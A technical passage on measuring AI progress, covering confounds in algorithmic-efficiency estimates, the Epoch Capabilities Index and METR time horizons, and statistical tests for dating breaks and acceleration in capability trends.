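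The choice of baseline therefore determines how much of this effect enters an efficiency series. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the effect small in their internal figures. A lab that compares this quarter's recipe with last quarter's no longer counts the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs. Historical series that reach back to 2012 are much more affected.

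Some of the link between scale and efficiency may also be real. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because compute was growing. Faster compute growth would then cause a real change in algorithms, probably after a delay, so the two breaks would be joint but not independent.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

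A token count weights text from a carefully edited textbook and spam equally, so gains from cleaner text end up in the efficiency estimate. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of it. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain.

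Patel and Han's experiments support this, at least for small models. From 2019 to 2025, changing only the dataset made training 12 times as efficient, and changing only the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlap, so the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. Over the same period, the datasets moved from web pages linked on Reddit to much larger crawls, filtered by models trained to recognise useful text.

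Data may not matter this much at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based set, but the benchmarks mostly resemble English web prose. Patel and Han also credit better recipes with keeping very large training runs stable enough to finish, a benefit that efficiency figures don't measure.

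Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also distort estimates of efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the smaller model's compute, so they mistake the compute used to train the larger one for an efficiency gain. Synthetic text has the same effect and also raises the token count. If many developers adopted it at once, data and efficiency would both appear to accelerate because of a single change in practice and some uncounted compute.

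The switch in 2022 to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens probably had a similar effect. It made training data grow faster, and it also counts as an algorithmic gain because it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss. Breaks in the two series at that date would meet the definition of a joint shift, but both would come from the same decision.

### Separating the inputs

Each of these links leaves a different pattern in the series and calls for a different control.

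| Cause | Apparent shift | Measurement that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated compute | Compute and efficiency break in opposite directions | Training runs with known compute |
| Methods that gain with scale | Compute and efficiency accelerate together | Old and new methods compared at the same several sizes |
| Better data | Efficiency accelerates, whatever happens to token counts | Old and new recipes crossed with old and new datasets |
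| Synthetic text or distillation | Efficiency accelerates, often with data | Compute totals that include the larger model |
| New balance of parameters and tokens | Data and efficiency accelerate together | Each method tested at its own best balance |

A simultaneous acceleration in compute and efficiency is weak evidence of two separate changes when the efficiency series comes from a long historical fit. The evidence is much stronger if the new methods also beat recent ones at a fixed amount of compute.

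Some developers already make this kind of comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large test models. The developer trains a baseline at every size and fits a scaling law to the results. For each proposed change, it calculates how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. If the baseline would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP to match a run of 2 × 10^20, the change has made training 1.5 times as efficient. Repeating this at every size shows whether the gain depends on scale. The developer applied the same standard to changes in the data mixture and changes in the training recipe, so it could measure the two separately.

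A ladder gives a reliable figure for one change at one developer. Outsiders could look for breaks in a series of such figures only if developers published them regularly, with dates, baselines and model sizes. Davidson has called on AI companies to release data on how they measure algorithmic progress. Until they do, outsiders have to choose between small experiments, which may miss what happens at the frontier, and historical fits, which can't fully separate efficiency from compute and data.

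## Putting model capability on one scale

To find out whether capability changed pace along with compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, analysts need a measure that works for models released years apart. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) rarely stays useful that long. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100% (saturation), so the benchmark separates only the models in between. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

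Two measures cover longer periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, ranks tasks by how long people need to complete them.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its statistical model comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

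score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

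GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.966, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72, so the predicted score is 72%. Under the same formula, progress on a single benchmark can appear to accelerate and then slow down even when capability rises at a constant rate. If ECI rose by ten points a year from 130 to 170, the yearly ARC-AGI scores would be about 4%, 24%, 72%, 96% and 99%.

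Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. This works because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks. Their scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are, so later models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the old ones. Scores near 0% or 100% reveal little, so a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend.

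The scores alone can't determine the scale, as Ho and colleagues explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale they were at 1.81 and 2.65. These scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, but the ratio between two growth rates is the same on either scale, so the choice of anchors can't create or remove a bend in the trend.

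A single number also doesn't show how models' strengths differ. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single capability with four skills and predicted held-out scores much better. However, it included human test-takers, whose strengths differ sharply from those of AI models. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores. The fit also settled on one set of skills only after the researchers added assumptions about how humans and successive models should rank.

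### Time horizons

METR has models attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and β is the steepness of the curve. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This is the ECI's curve with log h as capability and log t as difficulty, except that the difficulties come from human working times instead of the models' scores.

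A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and a model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also shows that success can be uneven near the horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

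METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. People had actually completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. METR estimated the length of the others. The new tasks changed the recent trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
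|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, with original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. Changing the tasks can therefore alter the measured pace of progress even when the models stay the same.

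METR has few tasks near the limit of what leading models can do. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May METR added a measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, but none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

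### How much the modelling choices matter

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry re-estimated the horizons in several reasonable ways, most of which lowered the figures for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove a penalty that METR had included by mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
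| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, generally within 10% for others |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Leave out the set of very short tasks | Less than 10% |

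The shape of the curve matters because the standard one predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve, which can push its 50% point further out. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Errors in task lengths also inflate the highest time horizons, since the tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose length METR overestimated.

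Most of these alternatives gave results within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction. Barry thought the choice of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

These choices affect the detection of recent breaks more than older ones. A 35% cut removes about 0.6 of a doubling. If it applied only to the newest model, it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about four and a half months when measured over two years, but to almost seven months, the long-run rate, when measured over six months. These choices are therefore unlikely to explain an apparent acceleration in 2024, but they could create or hide one in the most recent half-year.

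### The frontier as a running maximum

The capability frontier is the best score reached by any model up to a given date. Analysts build it by going through the models in order of release and keeping each one that outscores all earlier ones. Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept 17. In its September 2026 scores, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3 in October 2025, GPT-5.1 fell short a month later with 149.6, and Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1 five days after that.

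A running maximum favours models whose scores are too high by chance. If ten equally capable models each have an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. With two models, the excess is less than one point. Testing more models can therefore raise the measured frontier even if none of them is better.

More frequent releases have a similar effect. Suppose capability grows 15 points a year and the leading developer switches from releasing a model every six months to every two months. A chart that keeps the record flat between releases lags the developer's progress by an average of three months before the switch and one month after it, so the switch adds an extra 2.5 points to the charted frontier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases, and its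 main conclusions held.

Unreleased models leave gaps in the public record of capability. If developers start holding models back for longer, the public frontier slows and then speeds up when the models come out, even though progress inside the companies hasn't changed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos had no official ECI score, and the frontier that Epoch AI published in September still leaves it out. Including or omitting unreleased models can affect measured growth. According to the website Globaia, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic was higher than the company's own mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

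Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Between its December 2025 analysis and the September 2026 version, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, so the two swapped places. One point represents less than a month of recent progress, so shifts of this size hardly affect a long trend, but they can change which models set records. Anyone testing for a recent break should repeat the test on several dated versions of the index.

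### Does capability have a natural unit?

Benchmark results show which of two models did better, but not how much more capable it is. The distances between models on the ECI come from the assumed curve. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of one, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models.

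Changing the distances between scores can create or erase a bend in the trend. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year until it reaches 128 and 15 points a year after that. If each point above 128 counted as only 8/15 of a point, the models would keep their order and the trend would become a straight line. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain on the ECI is, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it.

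Time horizons have a natural unit, human working time, but it isn't obviously a unit of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was little more than one doubling.

The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from some point in 2024, which could reflect a flaw they share. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and may have weighted the ECI towards the skills that were improving fastest. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to accelerate as models moved from one set to the other.

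METR's data count against this explanation for the time horizon. The very short tasks make up roughly the first quarter of the total score. In the data Epoch AI used, a version of GPT-3.5 averaged 21% and the March 2023 GPT-4 averaged 36%, so the frontier had moved past the very short tasks more than a year before the acceleration. Leaving those tasks out also changes the estimates by less than 10%, or about three weeks of progress at a 131-day doubling time.

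The explanation is harder to rule out for the ECI. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in a separate index of several mathematics benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks are recent tests of difficult reasoning, so that index could have the same flaw. An index based on WeirdML alone showed no acceleration. That result is consistent with the explanation, but also with a real acceleration limited to skills that developers had targeted with reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably.

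Slower developers' models provide another check on whether the scale is stretched above about 128. If it is, they should also appear to speed up when they reach that level. Meta's largest Llama models went from 109.7 in February 2023 to 129.0 in July 2024, or about 14 points a year. Llama 4 Maverick then reached 133.0 in April 2025, or about 6 points a year. Llama slowed at the level where the frontier had sped up, which a stretched scale alone can't explain. But this is only one family, and its models differ greatly in size.

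The best reply to the objection uses results that don't depend on the spacing of the scale. METR's raw scores are average success rates on tasks, with no fitted curve. The best average among the models METR tested rose from 36% in March 2023 to 40% by early June 2024, then to 75% by November 2025. The two periods are similar in length. The number of tasks at each level of difficulty still affects the size of the gains, but the ECI's curve and its changing mix of benchmarks can't have produced them.

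The order of models on the ECI also suggests a real change in 2024. In December of that year the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without reasoning training scored 135.2. GPT-4.5, released two months later, reached only 137.6. Stretching the scale can change the size of these gaps but can't put GPT-4.5 ahead of o1. The case for a real change is therefore fairly strong for coding, mathematics and similar work. The size of the change depends on the scale, so "almost twice as fast" describes growth in the ECI rather than in capability itself.

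## Finding and dating a break in one series

Almost any chart of AI progress seems to bend somewhere. To test whether the bend is more than noise, an analyst chooses the data points, fits one straight line to them, and then fits a line that bends at each plausible date. If the best bent line fits better than the straight one by more than chance would allow, the analyst then works out how far the date could move without making the fit much worse.

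### Fitting a hinge

The choice of points comes first and needs a rule that doesn't depend on where the bend seems to be, such as every model that set a record on release. The bent line is

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + error

where y is the capability score, or the logarithm of a quantity such as compute, and t is time. This is the general equation for a break with its jump term left out, so it can represent only a kink. The term with d is called the hinge, and the slope is b before the date τ and b + d afterwards.

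For any fixed break date τ, ordinary least squares estimates the other three parameters. No such formula exists for τ, so the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. In an example about government debt and economic growth, Hansen tried 601 positions for the bend.

The two segments of the line have to be fitted together, because fitting the second separately and then shifting it to meet the first can make it fit worse than necessary. Epoch AI initially fitted them separately, then switched to a joint fit after a reader pointed out the problem. The change moved its estimated break by only one day.

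### Testing when the date comes from the data

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. The Chow test, a standard tool in economics, measures whether the improvement is too large to be luck. It calculates

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/q] / [S₁/(n − m)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors without a break, S₁ is the sum with one, q is the number of coefficients that change at the break, n is the number of observations, and m is the number of coefficients in the model with the break. For a hinge at a fixed date, q is 1 and m is 3. A large F means the break removes a lot of error for each coefficient it adds.

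The usual cut-offs for F are valid only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the series. An analyst who tests every date and reports the one with the largest F is much more likely to find a false break. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Choosing the date of a well-known event doesn't fully solve the problem if the event stood out because the chart seemed to bend there.

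The remedy is to take the largest F over all candidate dates, called sup-F, and compare it with the values that the largest F takes when there is no break. Richard Quandt suggested using the maximum in 1960, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gave the general treatment that made it usable. In a large sample with one changing coefficient, the 5% cut-off is 3.84 for a date fixed in advance. It rises to 8.68 for a date found by searching the middle 70% of the sample, and to 9.11 for the middle 80%, according to the table in Andrews (2003), a corrigendum to the 1993 paper.

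The search must exclude the ends of the sample, because a line fits any two points perfectly, whatever the true trend. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) describes software for such tests that lets the user set the share to exclude. Hansen (2012), in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding 15% at each end. Excluding the ends leaves the test with little power to detect a recent break, which is the kind forecasters most need to know about.

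Sup-F also finds too many breaks in small samples. Hansen's lecture tests a forecasting equation for US economic growth with about 50 years of quarterly data and seven coefficients. The large-sample table gave a p-value of 0.008, apparently strong evidence of a break. A simulation with the same explanatory variables and no break gave a p-value of 0.106, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

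Hansen's later paper describes a similar simulation for testing for a kink. The analyst fits a straight line, multiplies each of its errors by a random number to create an artificial series with no break, and finds the best-fitting hinge in that series. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of artificial series in which the hinge improved the fit at least as much as it did in the real series. In the debt example the p-value was 0.15. Hansen called the result inconclusive rather than negative, because the test would have detected a kink of the estimated size only about 70% of the time.

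The errors also need to be short-lived. If every advance permanently raises the level from which the next one starts, the series can drift away from a straight line for years without any change in its underlying growth rate. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews tests that work whether errors fade or persist. A capability frontier may need one of these tests, since a score that is too high by chance stays on the frontier until a higher score replaces it.

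### Looking for several breaks

A series can break more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method, which *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes as the most widely used, estimates all the dates together by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical, since three breaks can fall among 200 observations in about 1.3 million ways. But those observations contain only 20,100 possible segments, so the method calculates the error of each segment once and then finds the set of segments that covers the full series with the lowest total error.

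Bai and Perron describe three tests. The first compares no breaks with a chosen number of breaks, the second compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five, and the third compares a given number with one more. Casini and Perron advise starting with the second. A test for a single break can miss a series that speeds up and later returns to its old pace, because no single date divides it well. If the second test finds a break, the analyst uses the third to add breaks one at a time until another no longer improves the fit significantly. In simulations, this procedure estimated the number of breaks more accurately than information criteria did.

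A simpler approach is to find one break, split the series there and search each part for more. This finds all the breaks in many series, but it can fail for breaks in a linear trend, according to a 2017 result by Yang that Casini and Perron cite. Since AI analysts mostly work with trends that are linear on a logarithmic scale or on the ECI, they should estimate several breaks jointly.

### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

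In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a single change in slope in the ECI frontier, which consists of the 17 models out of 149 that set a record, from Gopher in December 2021 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose 85%, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

To compare the hinge with a straight line, Epoch AI used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For a least-squares fit, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons,

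AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2k

where n is the number of points, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. Lower is better. Epoch AI counted two parameters for the straight line (intercept and slope) and four for the hinge (those two, the change in slope and the date). The AIC was 48.8 for the line and 43.6 for the hinge.

Half the difference, used as an exponent, gives the evidence ratio:

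e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2) = e^2.6 ≈ 13.5

The data therefore favor the hinge by about 13.5 to 1, after the penalty for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes parameters more heavily, gave scores of 50.4 and 47.0. Epoch AI put the corresponding ratio at 5.7 to 1.

AIC is too lenient when there are few points for each parameter. The standard small-sample version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With 17 points and Epoch AI's parameter counts, this adds 0.9 to the straight line and 3.3 to the hinge:

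| | Parameters | AIC | Correction | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 0.9 | 49.7 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 3.3 | 46.9 |

The difference shrinks from 5.2 to 2.7, and the evidence ratio falls to about 4. Many statisticians also count the size of the errors as a parameter, which doesn't affect the AIC comparison but makes the small-sample correction larger and lowers the ratio to about 2. The hinge is still favored, but the margin would persuade few people who already doubted it.

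A sup-F test gives a similar result. Refitting the 17 scores gives a sum of squared errors of about 237 for the straight line and 138 for the hinge, so F is about 10. In an ordinary Chow test for a break on 8 April 2024, that would be significant at the 1% level, where the cut-off is 8.9. Andrews's cut-offs for a search over the middle 80% of the sample are 9.11 at the 5% level and 12.59 at the 1% level, so the break is significant at 5% but not at 1%. These cut-offs are only rough guides, because Andrews's theory assumes a large sample and explanatory variables without a trend. A simulation like Hansen's would suit 17 trending points better.

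Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times. The hinge had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%. Some acceleration is therefore more likely than not if the only choice is between a straight line and a line with one kink. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve, which could also fit faster growth later in the series.

### How precise is the date?

An estimated date needs an interval as much as an estimated slope does. Epoch AI used a bootstrap, which draws models at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. It rebuilt the frontier, refitted the hinge each time, and reported the range that held the middle 90% of the results:

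| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The slopes are more certain than the date of the break. The interval for the date covers 17 months and begins three days after the release of GPT-4. No model set a record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, so the frontier has no points in that gap to date a change.

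Bootstrap intervals of this kind can be unreliable for kinks. In simulations by Hansen, 90% intervals contained the true position 91% to 99% of the time, so many were wider than necessary. Intervals based on the usual standard errors did much worse, containing it 67% to 75% of the time. Hansen recommends forming the interval from every date at which the fit is not significantly worse than at the best date. These intervals contained the true position 87% to 91% of the time when the cut-off for significance came from a simulation.

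On the 17 ECI records, the sum of squared errors is 138 at the best break date. It rises to 155 if the break is placed in early December 2023, 159 on 12 September 2024, and 215 in mid-March 2023. With Hansen's large-sample cut-off, the 90% interval for the break date runs from about mid-November 2023 to late September 2024. A cut-off suited to so few records would widen the interval.

This interval includes 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's interval ends three and a half weeks earlier. The bootstrap lets the set of record-setting models change, because each resample leaves out about 37% of the models on average, while Hansen's method takes the 17 records as given. It would be a mistake to rule out September 2024 because it falls just outside one interval, or to treat 8 April as the date of a specific event.

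Break dates are hard to pin down in other fields too. In a growth example from Hansen's lecture, the estimated break was in the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave one from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate itself. Hansen suggests plotting the sum of squared errors against the candidate date. A sharp V indicates a well-dated break, and a shallow or irregular dip indicates a weak break or none.

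### How a jump misleads a hinge

All of these dates assume that the trend bent without jumping. Suppose instead that at date s the level rises suddenly by J and the slope also increases by d. If the analyst extends the new line backwards, it meets the old one at

s − J/d

A hinge model forces the two trend lines to meet at the break, so an upward jump in the data tends to shift the estimated break towards the earlier point where the two lines cross. The error in the date grows with the size of the jump relative to the change in slope.

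A later Epoch AI analysis, using scores from September 2026, makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Epoch AI sorted the record-setting models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to each, rather than searching for a date. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises about 6.4 points a year. The reasoning line runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and rises about 14.2 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points.

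Epoch AI didn't calculate where the lines cross, but its published values imply early February 2024. Dividing the 4.7-point gap between the lines by the difference in their slopes, 7.8 points a year, gives 0.60 years, or about seven months. A continuous fit could therefore put the start of the acceleration months before the first reasoning model even if nothing changed until that model came out. An April date for the kink is not evidence against reasoning training as the cause, though whether it was the cause is a separate question.

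The size of the jump is uncertain. The reasoning line starts with only two records in 2024, and one of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, slightly below the line. The non-reasoning series also continued for five months after o1-mini appeared, so the two lines describe groups of models that overlap in time rather than one frontier before and after a date.

A hinge model assumes there is no jump, so it can't test for one. *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing Continuity* (Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced the continuity test that Hansen had lacked. The test fits the series with and without requiring the two halves to meet, then uses simulation to judge whether the requirement makes the fit significantly worse. Applied to Hansen's debt data, it rejected a kink, with a p-value of 0.029. The hinge model had put the turning point at a debt of 43.8% of GDP. Allowing a jump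 lowered the estimate to 17.2%, with a 95% interval of 10.5% to 39%, which excludes the hinge estimate.

The type of break also determines how quickly the estimated date improves with more data. Hidalgo and colleagues show that the typical error is inversely proportional to the number of observations for a jump, to its square root for a kink the analyst knows is a kink, and to its cube root for a kink when the analyst has to allow for either. Halving the error therefore takes two, four or eight times as many observations. Their test is weak in small samples. In one simulation with 100 observations and a moderate jump, it detected the jump only 19% of the time, so it would probably be of little use with 17 records.

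Comparing fits of the alternatives is still informative. The last two rows of this table come from refitting the 17 scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis with two lines that don't have to meet, and both count the break date as a parameter. Epoch AI did not produce these two fits.

| Fit | Slopes, points a year | Sum of squared errors | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | 237 | 48.8 |
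| Hinge at 8 April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 138 | 43.6 |
| Separate lines, split at 12 September 2024 | 8.3, then 13.5 | 133 | 45.0 |
| Separate lines, split between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 14.6, then 16.0 | 87 | 37.8 |

A jump in September 2024 fits the records about as well as a kink in April. The estimated jump is again 4.7 points, and the one extra parameter makes the AIC slightly worse. We can't tell from these scores alone which of the two happened.

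The best fit has almost the same slope on both sides of the break. In this fit, progress is fast up to GPT-4, pauses for nearly a year while the record rises by less than one point, and then is fast again from a much lower level than the first line would have reached. After the small-sample correction, the evidence still favors this fit over the hinge by about 6 to 1, though that ratio isn't adjusted for having tried several kinds of break.

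The early slope is fragile, however, because it rests on only five models. Four of them came out within 14 weeks of each other, and Gopher's score has a 90% interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but without those models the slow period consists mainly of the pause after GPT-4. The ECI therefore gives good evidence that progress after early or mid-2024 was faster than in the year before, but much weaker evidence that it was faster than in 2022.

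## Telling a break from steady acceleration

A kinked line that fits better than a straight one shows that growth sped up, but not that it did so at a particular date. A curve that steepens a little every month would also fit better than a straight line.

For the 17 record scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, a straight line has an AIC of 48.8, a quadratic (one of the simplest smooth curves) has 46.1, and a line with a kink in April 2024 has 43.6, where lower is better. After the small-sample correction, the kinked line leads the quadratic by only one point, an evidence ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The scores are therefore some evidence that progress accelerated, but almost none that the change was sudden rather than gradual.

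The choice of curve matters most for long forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's task results, and all four fitted equally well. With a straight line on the logarithmic scale, AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, compared with mid-2028 to early 2032 with a quadratic.

### Eight curves and four measures

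In April 2026 Epoch AI compared kinks and smooth curves directly, by testing how well each predicted scores it had not been fitted to. The study used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight candidates to each:

| Candidate | Formula | Pace of progress |
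|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each type |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line or one kink, whichever has the lower BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
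| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the time horizon, which is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores available in June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later scores. It then added the next score, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The starting dates for the other measures ranged from January 2024 to January 2025, so that each curve began with at least four or five points. Epoch AI calculated errors over several forecast horizons but chose six months as the main one in advance, so it could not pick whichever horizon favored a particular curve.

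This kind of test needs no formula for penalizing extra parameters, because a curve that bends to fit past noise will usually predict badly. It also resembles a forecaster's actual task. But successive tests overlap, and the 22 months between June 2024 and the report's publication contain only three separate six-month periods.

Epoch AI therefore checked how easily the ranking changed. It left out one observation at a time (or, for daily data, one block of 10% of the days) and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner in one trial was enough. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

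The study also repeated every analysis on four versions of the data: the record-setting models, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily series that filled the gaps between records. The broad conclusions held in all four.

### Separate lines won, narrowly

The reasoning split predicted best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smooth, steepening curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

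The reasoning split also has an advantage over the smooth curves because it uses each new model's type as well as its release date, while they use only the date. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in June 2024, three months before the first one came out. The split's success shows that the two types of model differ, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the change.

The three measures are also not independent confirmations, because all of them rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them.

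On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, the acceleration is narrower than the other measures imply, although the benchmark's history may also be too short to show a change.

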